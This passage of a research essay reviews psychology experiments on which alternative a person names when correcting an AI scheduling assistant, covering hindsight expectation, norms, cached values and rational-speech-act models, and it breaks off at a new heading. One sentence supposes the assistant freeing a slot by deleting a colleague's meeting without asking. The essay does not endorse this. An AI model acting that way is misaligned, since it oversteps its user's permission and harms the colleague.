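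Whether people find an alternative plausible seems to be connected to whether they name it. *Plausibility sampling rather than difficulty influences sequential selection of episodic counterfactual thoughts* reports that plausibility affects which alternative people turn to next when they think through several versions of a past event. How hard an alternative is to imagine appears to matter less than one might guess, since Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard (2026), in *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty*, found that difficulty did not make simulations less plausible.

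### Expectation, closeness and hindsight compared

Besch and Gerstenberg, who analyzed the bank-robber joke discussed earlier, compared these explanations directly. They showed 200 people in the United States 15 short vignettes, three versions of each of five scenarios. In one, Sally opens a window in a hot room she shares with Frank, although the air conditioning would have worked better. Each participant was in one of four groups and chose one of three options for every vignette.

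One group of 51 people read a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" and picked the alternative they thought the questioner had in mind. The other three groups never saw the why-question. One judged which alternative could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another judged which was closest to what she did, and the third judged which could have happened instead, which Besch and Gerstenberg call hindsight expectation. They then compared the share of people who chose each option in the why-question group with the share in each of the other groups.

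| Judgement | Correlation with foil choice | Variance explained alone | Coefficient in combined regression | Typical probability given to the chosen foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | .58 | 33% | −0.37 | 29% |
| Closeness | .62 | 37% | 0.10 | 36% |
| Hindsight expectation | .82 | 67% | 1.16 | 40% |

The last column comes from a second analysis, in which Besch and Gerstenberg used each judgement to predict individual choices. It converts their total scores into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model assigned to the foil a person picked, across 765 choices (51 people times 15 vignettes). Guessing among three options would give 33 per cent. Hindsight expectation and closeness both did better than that, and prior expectation did worse.

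Hindsight expectation's score of 40 per cent was close to the best possible without knowing more about each participant, because participants often disagreed with one another. When Besch and Gerstenberg used half of the participants to predict the other half, the score was equivalent to about 42 per cent.

Prior expectation correlates positively with foil choice, even though its coefficient in the combined regression is negative. The negative coefficient means that, between two options equal in hindsight expectation and closeness, the one that seemed likelier beforehand tends to be chosen less often. Prior and hindsight expectation correlate at .86, and hindsight expectation correlates with foil choice at .82. If prior expectation mattered only through this overlap, its own correlation with foil choice should be about .86 × .82, or .71. The actual correlation is only .58, so the regression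 gives prior expectation a negative coefficient.

The result may reflect alternatives that looked likely until the event made them less relevant, so it doesn't mean that expecting something makes people less likely to use it as a foil. Before Sally acts, a reader might expect Frank to do something about the heat, because he wants cooler air. Once she has opened the window, the natural contrast is that she could have turned on the air conditioning. Besch and Gerstenberg offer this explanation after seeing the result, and the coefficient rests on little data. There are 45 options, but the three shares in each vignette add up to 100 per cent, so only 30 can vary freely. Because the two predictors are so closely related, a few vignettes could strongly influence the coefficient's sign.

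There is also reason to discount the lead of hindsight expectation somewhat, because "What do you think could have happened instead?" is very nearly a request for a foil. Like the why-question, it has people look for an alternative to the same event, so some agreement between the answers is unsurprising. But knowing the outcome can't be the whole explanation, because the closeness group also knew what had happened and its judgements predicted foils much less well.

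The experiment suggests that people name alternatives they expected, or ones close to what happened, mainly because those alternatives also tend to seem possible afterwards. This fits Kahneman and Miller's proposal that people construct the alternatives once they know what happened.

### Whether language models choose the same foils

In a second experiment, Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same vignettes to four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered every question 50 times, each time with a single letter.

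Llama's most frequent choice of foil matched the most frequent human choice in 12 of the 15 vignettes, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral's in six and Qwen's in five, the number expected from guessing. Hindsight expectation correlated with foil choice in three of the models, though more weakly than in people, explaining 37 per cent of the variance for GPT-5.2, 31 for Llama and 16 for Mistral. There was no such correlation for Qwen. Besch and Gerstenberg also tried to predict each model's individual foil choices from its own judgements of expectation and closeness, but the predictions were no better than guessing for any model.

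The models also reproduced the spread of human answers poorly. On a measure where lower is better, predicting one half of the human participants from the other half scored 0.86, and assigning equal probability to the three options would have scored 1.10. The four models scored between 1.65 and 2.63, probably because they favoured one answer too heavily where people were divided. This is a serious fault in a system that has to infer what someone meant, because its confidence should be lower when the meaning is unclear.

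All four models are now outdated. OpenAI has moved on to its GPT-6 series, and the other three were already old when the experiment ran. The models also had to answer with one letter, so they couldn't reason first. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well current assistants infer foils.

### From why-questions to corrections

Besch and Gerstenberg studied which foil a listener attributes to someone else, whereas a correction comes from the person who has the foil in mind. They note that the listener learns what happened from the why-question, while the questioner already knew. Their explanation of why hindsight matters therefore applies to the listener. The experiment didn't test whether hindsight also matters for the person making a correction, but norm theory gives a reason to expect it, since she too has just seen the booking and is comparing it with alternatives that it brings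 to mind.

The participants also chose from three prepared options. A user who types a reply has to come up with an alternative herself, and she may never think of one that nobody would reject if it were listed. Dixon and Byrne's participants did write their own alternatives, but on behalf of a fictional gambler.

A bigger difference is that people ask "why?" out of curiosity, about pleasant surprises as well as unpleasant ones, while someone who corrects an assistant is dissatisfied and wants something to change. The Sally vignettes give the reader no reason to care whether she opens the window. Expectation may help determine which alternatives come to mind, but the trainers of the virtual dog punished a route they had reason to expect, so they seem to have judged the dog by some other standard.

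Xie and Beck (2022), in *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality*, studied what listeners infer from counterfactual statements. British psychology students read what two people said after similar misfortunes. One person spoke about what might have been, and the other only about what had happened. The students then guessed which circumstances each person had faced.

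| What the students had to decide | Chose the person who spoke of what might have been |
|---|---|
| Who missed the plane by less time | 33 of 42 |
| Who was delayed by his own decision to go to a bar | 47 of 49 |
| Who had taken an unusual route home | 85 of 120 |

When a speaker mentioned an alternative, the students took it as evidence that the alternative had been within reach. The result for closeness is less certain than the others. When Xie and Beck showed another 80 students only one traveller and asked whether he had missed his plane by five minutes or an hour, only 27 chose five minutes, and some of them pointed out that planes usually leave on schedule. Whether the speaker mentioned one alternative or several made no clear difference in any of the experiments.

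An assistant could reason in the same way. "10:00, not 8:00" suggests that the user believes 10:00 was free and that the assistant could have booked it. The more this belief explains why she mentioned 10:00, the weaker her reply is as evidence that 10:00 is her favourite time. A learner that attributes the whole remark to her preferences will overestimate how much it reveals about them.

### What an expected or close alternative reveals about reward

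The alternative a person expected can still reveal something about reward, depending on why they expected it. A user may expect a meeting at 10:00 because she assumes the assistant knows what she likes, or only because meetings are usually at 10:00.

In the two hypotheses from the previous section, an A user likes 10:00 best and a B user likes 14:00 best, and the assistant starts by giving each a probability of one half. Suppose the user always objects to an 8:00 booking and names the hour she expected. She expected her favourite hour 20 per cent of the time. Otherwise she expected the customary hour, which is 10:00 in 90 per cent of cases and 14:00 in the rest. An A user then says "10:00" with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, and a B user with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Hearing "10:00" raises the probability of A only to 56 per cent. If she expected her favourite hour half the time,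 the same reply would raise it to 68 per cent.

The share can change as she gets to know the assistant. A new user may expect it to understand her, while someone who has watched it follow the office timetable for months may expect only the timetable. The same words from the second user should then count for less, even if her preferences haven't changed.

If people name the closest alternative they prefer, their choice supports a different inference. Suppose the user starts from 8:00, moves through the day in hourly steps, and names the first hour she likes better. If she says 9:00, the assistant learns only that she prefers it to 8:00. If she says 10:00, it learns that she prefers 10:00 to 8:00 but does not prefer 9:00 to 8:00. It learns nothing about 11:00, which it would wrongly rule out if it thought she was naming her favourite.

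Under the nearest-hour rule, the two plausible users from the first calendar example, the late starter and the mid-morning person, would both say "9:00" rather than "10:00", because both prefer 9:00 to 8:00. If the assistant assumed this rule and heard a user say "10:00", it would have to conclude that she is some other kind of user or that she doesn't choose her alternative this way.

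## Do people name the alternative they think is normal or good?

Ten o'clock is a common hour for a meeting, and most people would also consider it reasonable. Either fact might explain why the user thought of it. Psychologists call what is usual a descriptive norm and what people consider right or good a prescriptive norm. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews research across the cognitive sciences and concludes that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable.

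If this view is right, a foil gives a learner more evidence about reward than it would if people chose foils by expectation or closeness. If good hours come to mind more readily than bad ones, the hour a user names is evidence about value even before the user compares it with 8:00. But the user may be relying on someone else's standard of what is good, and an hour that is usually good may not be good today.

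### Frequency times goodness

Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, asked 100 people for the first number that came to mind for everyday quantities, such as the hours of television "for a person to watch in a day". Another 100 people estimated either the average amount or the ideal one. For television, they put the average at 3.4 hours and the ideal at 1.6, while the first group's answers averaged 2.9. Across 40 quantities, the first group's answers fell between the average and the ideal in 26 cases, about twice as many as expected by chance.

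The average mattered more than the ideal, with regression coefficients of 0.77 and 0.18 on a logarithmic scale. The wording may have favoured the ideal a little, because participants who estimated ideals read the same phrase, "for a person to watch", while those who estimated averages read about the hours a person "watches".

The second experiment avoids this problem. Its 400 participants saw how many minutes each of 100 people had spent in the past week on an invented hobby, "flubbing", along with a health grade for each amount. Half of the participants read that doctors recommend flubbing as much as possible, and the other half read that flubbing for more than a few minutes a week is dangerous. Within each half, some saw amounts that clustered around 45 minutes and others saw two clusters, around 35 and 75. The researchers then asked, without forewarning, for the first number of minutes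 that came to mind. The answers averaged 60 among people who had learned that flubbing was healthy and 34 among those who had learned that it was harmful. The two groups' estimates of the average amount they had seen differed much less (49 and 41 minutes).

Bear and colleagues compared three models of how likely an amount x is to come to mind:

Frequency only: Stat(x) + C

Sum: w₁ · Stat(x) + w₂ · Ideal(x) + C

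Product: Stat(x) · Ideal(x) + C

Stat(x) is how common the amount was, Ideal(x) is how good it was, and C gives every amount a small chance. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the relative importance of frequency and goodness in the sum. When flubbing was healthy, the researchers modelled goodness as

Ideal(x) = e^(c(x − 80)) + b for x below 80, and 1 otherwise,

where c sets how steeply goodness falls away from the best amounts and b is roughly how good the worst amounts still are. For harmful flubbing, they used the mirror image of this curve.

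Under the sum, a very common amount comes to mind even if it is bad, whereas the product requires an amount to be both common and good. The product fitted best, with a negative log likelihood (a measure of misfit) of 1,567, compared with 1,642 for the sum and 1,674 for frequency alone, although the sum had two more adjustable parameters. The best fit had c at 0.084 and b at 0.047. With those values, if flubbing is healthy, 75 minutes has a goodness of 0.70 and 35 minutes has 0.07. So when both amounts are equally common, the model predicts that people will think of 75 about nine times as often (the constant C keeps the ratio just below ten).

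Any extra information might have shifted people's answers, so Bear and colleagues ran a control experiment with 101 people. Some learned how healthy each amount of flubbing was, and others learned the altitude at which each person had flubbed, with the labels arranged in the same pattern. The first amount that came to mind averaged 35 minutes in the health group and 41 in the altitude group. The difference was in the predicted direction but only modestly significant (p = .038), so the evidence that goodness has a special effect is weaker than the evidence for the product rule.

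The participants had never flubbed, so their idea of a good amount came from the doctors, not their own tastes. A person can evidently think of the recommended amount first without wanting it.

*The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"* (Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz, 2025) found the same effect in adults with a different invented object, a tool whose length affected how well it worked. The adults' first thoughts leaned towards the better length, but their predictions about a randomly picked tool did not, so they could still tell what was common when asked. Children aged six to nine leaned towards the better length in both tasks. When participants were told only what made the tool worse, the effect on first thoughts disappeared at every age. If this carries over to offices, praising late-morning meetings may make people think of 10:00, while only warning against early meetings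 may not.

When users give their reasons, they may also mix what is common with what is good. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked people about the average, ideal and normal amounts of 20 everyday things. For 14 of them, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal. For instance, people guessed that the average person watches four hours of television a day but said that about three is normal. A user who adds "we normally meet at ten" may therefore partly mean that ten is a proper time to meet.

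### What is usually good and what is good now

People can judge how good an action is by working out its consequences in the present situation, or by relying on a stored impression of how well it has turned out before. Psychologists call this impression a cached value. Someone with a high cached value for steak thinks "steak is good" even when cooking for a vegetarian.

Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, propose that people use cached values to come up with a few options and situation-specific values to choose among them. They simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time, in which evaluating an action took one unit and performing it took 25. If the agent evaluated every action, it had time to act only once. It could act 41 times if it evaluated none, but only out of habit. Whenever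 cached values were an imperfect guide to the situation, the agent earned most by evaluating between two and 12 options with high cached values. The simulation shows why this method would make sense, and nine experiments with 3,972 participants tested whether people use it.

In the first study, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They chose a dinner, listed every food they had thought of, and rated each one for how much they generally liked it and how well it suited the situation. Of the foods that came to mind, 66 per cent scored above the midpoint for general liking, but only 49 per cent did for suitability. Of the foods that people chose, 85 per cent scored above the midpoint for suitability.

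In the second experiment, people cooked for a friend on crutches, who had similar restrictions, and didn't eat any of the food themselves. How much people liked a food in general was again a much better predictor of whether it came to mind than how well it suited the friend. A manager who corrects a booking made for a colleague might likewise start from times that suit her own schedule.

People often eat what they like, so these results could reflect habit alone. In the third experiment, the researchers also asked how often people ate each food. Liking predicted what came to mind nearly three times as strongly as frequency did. All three experiments relied on memory and on ratings participants gave afterwards, and the researchers had to infer what people had not thought of.

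The next three experiments removed that uncertainty by using the 12 months of the year as options. Participants first learned how many points each month was worth, with the points assigned at random. They then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, and they knew that the old points no longer mattered. Months with more points still came to mind more often, although the points had little influence on which month people finally chose. The effect was small. In the first two of these experiments, the odds of thinking of the most valuable month were roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times those of thinking of the least valuable one. (The very worst months also got a small boost, perhaps because they stood out.)

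People also struggle not to think of options they like. When Morris and colleagues asked participants for the dinner they would least want, they kept thinking of foods they liked. They were over six times as likely to do this as to think of a disliked food when trying to come up with a dinner they wanted.

To see what the two-stage method means for a correction, suppose the user is abroad this week, in another time zone. The assistant books an 8:00 meeting, which is worth nothing to her either at home or this week. The other hours have these invented values:

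| Hour | Usual value | Value this week |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 3 | 1 |
| 11:00 | 2 | 2 |
| 14:00 | 1 | 0 |
| 19:00 | 0 | 3 |

If she thinks only of the two hours that usually suit her best, 10:00 and 11:00, she says "11:00, not 8:00" because 11:00 is the better of the two this week. The assistant can safely conclude that 11:00 suits her better than 8:00 this week. If it also knows how she came up with the hour, it can infer that 11:00 is one of the hours that usually suit her. It would be wrong to conclude that 11:00 is the best hour this week, because 19:00 would suit her better and she never thought of it, or that 11:00 is her favourite hour in general, because that is 10:00.

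A foil can reveal what is usually good for a person but miss what she wants now. The error is worst in unusual situations, where the best option has no record of success. In routine situations, cached and current values mostly agree, so the learner loses little by ignoring the difference. *Retrieval-constrained valuation* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) supports the general picture. Its model of open-ended choices between goods predicted new choices better when it combined memory retrieval with valuation than when it used either alone.

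### Wrongdoing and malfunction

Some alternatives hardly come to mind because they are immoral. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) asked people what someone could do in a difficult situation, such as a car breaking down on the way to the airport. The options included taking a taxi, hijacking a car, selling one's own car for a ride, and levitating. People who had time to reflect rarely called the immoral or irrational options impossible, but people who had to answer within 1.5 seconds did so almost 40 per cent of the time (Phillips, *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, TheScienceBreaker).

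In *The moral landscape of war*, Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the effect in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before data collection. They also found that the effect varied with how immoral the act was. But a wartime setting, in which killing combatants is permissible, did not change people's answers in the way the researchers had expected. This suggests that the default may adapt slowly when the rules change.

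If people name the alternative they think is normal or good by default, other alternatives would be missing from a record of their corrections. For example, the assistant could have freed up 10:00 by deleting a colleague's meeting without asking. Hardly any user will say it should have, but users who wouldn't have minded may be as unlikely to think of this as users who would have been appalled. The assistant can therefore learn little from the absence of this foil about whether users would object to the deletion.

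However, the participants were judging whether actions were possible, not naming alternatives. People can also imagine wrongdoing when they need to. In Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Phillips suggests that people use the restricted way of thinking for their own actions and those of people close to them, and a more open way for the bad things others might do. Users might well think in the more open way when they worry about what an AI will do next. But a correction is about what the AI should have done, which seems closer to planning one's own actions.

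Rules also affect which part of an event people want to change. *Causation and norms of proper functioning* (Phillips and Kominsky, 2017) described a vending machine with several levers. One lever dispensed erasers but regularly malfunctioned and also released a broken pencil. A professor and an administrative assistant each used the machine, and later a student who needed a pencil could not get one. Participants judged whether it was relevant to consider how each person could have acted differently, or how each lever could have worked differently.

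If the professor had broken a rule against taking pencils, participants tended to think it relevant to consider what he could have done differently, but not how his lever could have worked differently. If the lever had malfunctioned, they tended to think the lever's alternatives were relevant, but not the professor's. The lever malfunctioned often, so its failure wasn't surprising, but participants still compared it with how it was supposed to work. *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* (Kominsky and Phillips, 2019) develops the same explanation, that breaking a norm makes alternatives to the violation more relevant.

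A user may object to an 8:00 booking because the scheduling assistant overstepped, like the professor, or because it wasn't working as it should, like the lever. If her calendar is set to start at 10:00, "10:00, not 8:00" may only mean that the assistant ignored the setting. The setting may reflect her preferences, but it may also be out of date or somebody else's choice. Participants in the vending-machine study had no stake in its rules but still used them to decide which alternatives were relevant.

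### First and later thoughts

A user who corrects an assistant in passing will usually give the first acceptable alternative she thinks of. *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems* (Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips, 2022) examined how first thoughts differ from later ones. In three studies, 477 people read about problems such as a friend who arrives at a concert without his ticket, and listed six or eight things they could do. The researchers used language models to measure how similar the suggestions were in meaning.

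First suggestions were the most similar across people, and later ones varied more. Participants also rated their own first suggestions best, and average ratings fell almost steadily with each later position. The correlation between position and average rating was −0.99 across six positions, which shows how regular the decline was, not how large. Participants might have rated an idea highly because it was their first, but an automatic measure of how positive the wording was also fell.

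The first foil a user names is likely to be a good one, but if most people would have named it, a learner can infer little from it about how she differs from others. Her second or third suggestion might be more individual, but later suggestions don't reflect only taste. Srinivasan and colleagues found that each person's later answers to different problems grew more alike. One participant, for example, suggested doing nothing both about a friend's trapped arm and about a shortage of money.

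The product rule also treats each thought as independent of the one before. Dracheva and Phillips (2025), in *Naturalistic action sampling as foraging in the option space*, argue that people search for options as animals search for food, exploring one patch and then jumping to another. They asked 134 people to list as many actions as they could in three minutes per problem. Most pauses between ideas were short and a few were very long, as the foraging account predicts, although another distribution often fitted the pauses better than the one they proposed. If people search this way, the meeting time a user names depends partly on the first time she considers. A user who starts at 8:00 may consider other morning times before any in the afternoon, even if afternoon meetings are common and good.

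Experiments by Tracey Mills and Jonathan Phillips with over 2,000 people indicate that what comes to mind depends on qualities such as being striking or dangerous, as well as on frequency and value (reported in Nautilus, 2023).

### Preference, rule or convention

Even if a foil is both common and good, the assistant still needs to know whose idea of good it reflects. The user may like 10:00 herself. Or her office may have agreed not to meet before 10:00 so that parents can take their children to school, and she may think the agreement is right even though she has no children and would rather start at 9:00. Or she may find 8:00 too early and name 10:00 because her team has always met then, without caring much which later hour she gets.

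The experiments show that more than one of these sources can bring an option to mind. In the flubbing study, people's thoughts followed medical advice about a hobby that didn't interest them. In the months experiments, each participant had a different random set of values, so a shared rule or custom couldn't explain why valuable months came to mind. Neither result shows which source is more common in corrections.

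The difference affects what the assistant learns. In the earlier hypotheses, an A user values 10:00 at 2 and 14:00 at 1, and a B user values them the other way round. Suppose that 90 per cent of the team's meetings are at 10:00 and 10 per cent at 14:00, and that an hour comes to mind in proportion to its frequency times its goodness. As before, the user names that hour if it seems better than 8:00, and the assistant, which starts by giving A and B equal probability, logs every booking.

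| Source of the goodness | Probability of A after "10:00" | Probability of A after "14:00" |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own values | 58% | 19% |
| A standard that A and B users share | 55% | 45% |

If users judge how good an hour is by a shared standard, that judgment affects A and B users equally and doesn't help tell them apart. If they judge by their own values, naming the uncommon hour, 14:00, is strong evidence that someone is a B user. Most users would think of 10:00 anyway, but 14:00 comes to mind 18 per cent of the time for a B user and only 5 per cent for an A user.

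People seem to reason in a similar way about each other. *Inverse option generation* describes a friend who is planning dinner for a vegetarian couple and considers pizza, burritos and penne alfredo before choosing a stir-fry. Pizza and burritos could occur to anyone, but penne alfredo is less obvious, so thinking of it suggests that the friend especially likes it. Four studies found that people make such inferences even from options the other person rejects. An observer can treat the penne as evidence of what the friend generally likes and the stir-fry as evidence of what seemed best for these guests.

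To tell whether the user is expressing a preference, a rule or a convention, the assistant could watch what she does in two other situations. In the first, the team's usual meeting time moves to 9:00, but the assistant keeps booking 8:00. In the second, it books her colleagues an 8:00 meeting that she won't attend.

| Why she says "10:00" | After the usual hour moves to 9:00 | When the 8:00 meeting is for others |
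|---|---|---|
| She likes 10:00 | Still says "10:00" | Lets it stand |
| She endorses the school-run rule | Still says "10:00" | Objects |
| She knows it as the usual hour | Says "9:00" | Lets it stand |

If the person likes 10:00, her correction gives the assistant a reason to book that hour for her. If she endorses the rule, her correction shows that she cares about other people's mornings, but the assistant should not infer that 10:00 suits her best. If she was only following the convention, her correction shows that 8:00 is bad but reveals little about which later hour she would enjoy most.

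Neither test is perfect. A user may object to a colleague's meeting because she expects complaints, or overlook it even though she supports the rule. And if 10:00 has worked well for her for years, its cached value may keep bringing it to mind for weeks after the team changes its usual hour. During that time, the assistant could mistake an old habit for a preference.

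## Do people name the alternative that suits the conversation?

On the communicative view, a user who says "10:00, not 8:00" picks the alternative that she thinks will tell the assistant what it needs to know. If the assistant always gets the day right but keeps starting too early, she may say "10:00" to show that it should start later, even if 10:00 is neither her favourite hour nor the first one she thought of.

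### Contrast classes, stress and context

The view grew out of the philosophy of explanation. Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question comes with a contrast class, a set of alternatives that did not come true, and that a good answer explains why the fact came true instead of one of them.

Gijsbers (2011) adds in *Explanation and determination* that whatever the foil shares with the fact needs no explaining. If a friend asks a man who hates the theatre why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, the man need only say that he prefers contemporary plays. He doesn't have to explain why he went to a play at all. Similarly, a user who says "10:00, not 8:00" treats the meeting itself as settled, but may dread meetings at any hour.

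Gijsbers also warns against confusing a contrast within one case with a contrast between two cases. Someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones fell ill is asking about two people, both of whom could have fallen ill. A correction can also compare two cases. A user who says "You gave Priya 10:00 and me 8:00" mentions 10:00 but may be complaining about unequal treatment. If so, moving Priya to 8:00 might satisfy the user as well as moving the user to 10:00 would.

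The psychologist Denis Hilton treated explanation as a kind of conversation, in which people follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, such as giving as much information as the listener needs and keeping to what is relevant. According to Miller's summary of the research, the foil in a why-question helps the listener see what the questioner doesn't know. In a correction, by contrast, the user knows something that the assistant doesn't, so a cooperative user would choose a foil to fill that gap.

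Speakers also mark contrasts by stressing a word. "Book it at TEN" contrasts ten with other hours, while "BOOK it at ten" contrasts booking the meeting with, for example, only suggesting it. Linguists call the stressed part the focus, and in Mats Rooth's theory it adds a set of alternatives to the sentence's ordinary meaning. Typing removes the stress, so a typed "book it at ten" could be correcting either the hour or the failure to book. Adding "not 8:00" shows that the correction is about the hour.

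Listeners have to work out from context what a speaker leaves unsaid. In *Background shifts affect explanatory style*, Chin-Parker and Bradner (2010) found that changing the background to a sequence of events affected whether people explained it by its mechanism or by its purpose. In 2017 they argued that people infer the contrast class from context, but it is still unknown which cues people use.

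An explicit contrast has a similar effect. In *How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings*, participants explained why objects float. When the researchers introduced a contrasting situation, the share of explanations based on a contrast rose from 35.5 to 64.4 per cent, while the share that cited a property of the object or the liquid, such as density, fell from 46.1 to 18.5 per cent. An assistant that shows last week's calendar next to this week's might change what its user complains about. These studies show that context influences which contrasts people draw, but they don't show that speakers choose a contrast to suit their listener.

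### The rational speech act model

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes the earlier philosophical proposals as informal and makes the idea precise with tools from cognitive science, such as the rational speech act model. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) introduce this model in *How to talk so AI will learn* with the example of Alice, who says "I ate some of the cookies."

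The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows only what words conventionally mean. To this listener, "some" is true whether Alice ate one cookie or all of them. The model then adds a speaker, who tends to choose the sentence that will best lead the literal listener to the truth. If Alice had eaten every cookie, she would probably have said "all", because it is more precise. Finally, a pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker's choice. Because Alice said "some" when she could have said "all", this listener infers that she probably left a few.

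In symbols, with w for a possible state of the world and u for what the speaker says:

Literal listener: P(w | u) ∝ L(u, w)

Speaker: P(u | w) ∝ exp(β · U(u, w))

Pragmatic listener: P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) · P(w)

L(u, w) is 1 if sentence u is true in state w and 0 if it is false. U is usually the logarithm of the probability the literal listener would give to the true state. The speaker's line is the Boltzmann formula again, with sentences as the options. The last line is Bayesian updating.

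To apply this to a correction, suppose the assistant has booked Tuesday at 8:00. The user may object to the hour, the day or both, and the assistant considers the three equally likely. She can reply "Tuesday at 10:00", "Thursday at 8:00" or "Thursday at 10:00". A reply counts as true if she has no complaint about the slot it names. "Tuesday at 10:00" is true only if the hour alone was wrong. "Thursday at 10:00" is true in all three cases, so a literal listener learns nothing from it.

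With β at 1, the speaker uses each true reply in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then give to her actual complaint. If only the hour bothers her, that is 1 for "Tuesday at 10:00" and one third for "Thursday at 10:00", so she says "Tuesday at 10:00" 75 per cent of the time. If the day and the hour both bother her, only "Thursday at 10:00" will do. The pragmatic listener uses these figures to work out what each reply means:

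| Reply | Only the hour was wrong | Only the day was wrong | Both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday at 10:00" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| "Thursday at 8:00" | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| "Thursday at 10:00" | 17% | 17% | 67% |

If the alternative a person names differs from the booking in one feature, this suggests that the feature was wrong. If it differs in two, this suggests that both were wrong.

A speaker like this may pass over a slot she likes better. Suppose she objects only to the hour, but would enjoy Thursday half a point more than Tuesday, and this adds half a point to the utility of saying "Thursday at 10:00". She still says "Tuesday at 10:00" 65 per cent of the time, because it makes her complaint clearer. If she cared only about getting the better of these two slots, she would name Tuesday 38 per cent of the time. An assistant that assumed she always names her favourite slot would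 wrongly conclude that she prefers Tuesday. If it treated her reply as a message instead, it would correctly conclude that the hour was wrong and Tuesday was acceptable.

How much a detail reveals also depends on whether the speaker would have mentioned it anyway. *Production expectations modulate contrastive inference* applies the model to adjectives. Listeners who hear an adjective such as "tall" favour an object more strongly if they expect speakers to use the word for that object and not for the others. By the same logic, a user who always gives the day and the hour reveals little by repeating "Tuesday". If she normally gives only the hour, "Tuesday at 10:00" is a hint that the day should stay the same.

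### What listeners infer from an explanation

People do seem to draw inferences from a speaker's choice of words, at least when they hear explanations. Suppose, for example, that Suzy has to pass tests in anatomy and physiology to get into medical school, and that she knows one subject well and the other badly. If she says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!", a listener would intuitively infer that anatomy was the subject she might well have failed.

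In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg tested this kind of inference in two experiments. Some participants watched animations of two balls rolling towards barriers. One barrier stopped 80 per cent of balls and the other stopped 20 per cent. Both balls got through, and a third ball then went through a gate. In one setup, both balls had to hit the third to send it through, and in the other a hit from either was enough. Other participants saw two employees enter an office and set off a motion detector, although their boss had told one of them to stay away.

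The 154 participants in the first experiment chose which of the two causes to cite. When the outcome required both, 89 per cent cited the abnormal one (the ball that was unlikely to get through, or the employee who broke the rule), compared with 32 per cent when either would have been enough. Participants then read a fictional observer's explanation and judged whether the cause he cited was the abnormal one. On a scale where 100 meant definitely abnormal, they averaged 85 when the outcome required both causes and 41 when one was enough.

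In the second experiment, 143 people knew which cause was abnormal and had to infer from an explanation whether the outcome had required both causes. When choosing explanations themselves, they cited the abnormal cause 87 per cent of the time if both causes were necessary and 33 per cent if one was sufficient. If the two setups are equally likely beforehand, an explanation that cites the abnormal cause implies a 72.5 per cent chance, or 0.87/(0.87 + 0.33), that both were necessary. Participants' actual answers averaged 74 on a scale from 0 to 100.

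These inferences depend on knowing the speaker's habits. In the second experiment, 44 people cited the abnormal cause in both setups, and a listener who knew that a speaker did this would learn nothing about the setup from the speaker's explanation. The participants didn't know Ben's habits, so Kirfel and colleagues assume that each participant considered what they would have said in his place. The data fit this assumption, because people whose own choices changed with the setup drew stronger conclusions from Ben's words.

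Ben was explaining an event, not proposing an alternative, so the experiments apply to corrections only by analogy. The analogy suggests that the assistant needs a record of how its user usually makes corrections. If she says "10:00" whenever she dislikes a booking, whatever is wrong with it, the assistant learns very little from her changing only the hour.

### Teaching for one booking or for many

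Sumers and colleagues adapted the model to speakers who care about what the listener does, and not just about what it believes. Their speaker is a guide who helps tourists pick mushrooms. The guide can give an instruction, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that blue mushrooms are worth −2. What a helpful guide should say depends on the horizon H, the number of choices the tourist will make after hearing the advice:

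U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

U_present is the reward the tourist can expect from the patch in front of them, and U_future is the average reward they can expect across patches they might visit later. An instruction works well now but is useless in a patch without the mushroom it names, while a description can help in any patch. In one simulation, the speaker with the longest horizon described the value of green, which made no difference to the current choice but mattered most for later ones.

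In the experiment that followed, 99 participants acted as guides and chose a total of 2,772 messages from menus. Each tourist was about to visit one patch that the guide could see and zero, one or three patches that the guide could not see. Guides mostly gave instructions when there was only one patch and descriptions when there were more, and all but three guides used both.

Sumers and colleagues then compared ways of learning from these messages. They scored each learner by the average reward it would earn in future patches, out of a maximum of 1.75. A literal listener scored 0.79. Two pragmatic listeners that each assumed a fixed horizon scored 0.83 and 0.91, and one that inferred the horizon and the rewards together scored 0.94. A listener told the true horizon scored slightly lower, at 0.93, probably because participants did not behave exactly as the theory predicts.

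The calendar user's "10:00, not 8:00" is close to an instruction, while "nothing before 9:30" is a description. If she could easily have stated a rule but named only a slot, she is probably thinking about this meeting, and the assistant should be cautious about generalising. The improvement over the literal listener came mainly from instructions, so working out the speaker's purpose may matter most for messages that resemble instructions, as foils do. But in simulations reported in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a listener that assumed too long a horizon did worse than one that took the speaker literally.

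A speaker who cares only about the listener's behaviour also has a reason to exaggerate. She might ask for 11:00 when 10:00 would do, to make sure the early bookings stop. The guides could have overstated how good a feature was, but they regularly chose true descriptions even when an exaggerated one would have earned the tourist more. No one has tested whether people are equally honest when they name a foil.

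### What the wording adds

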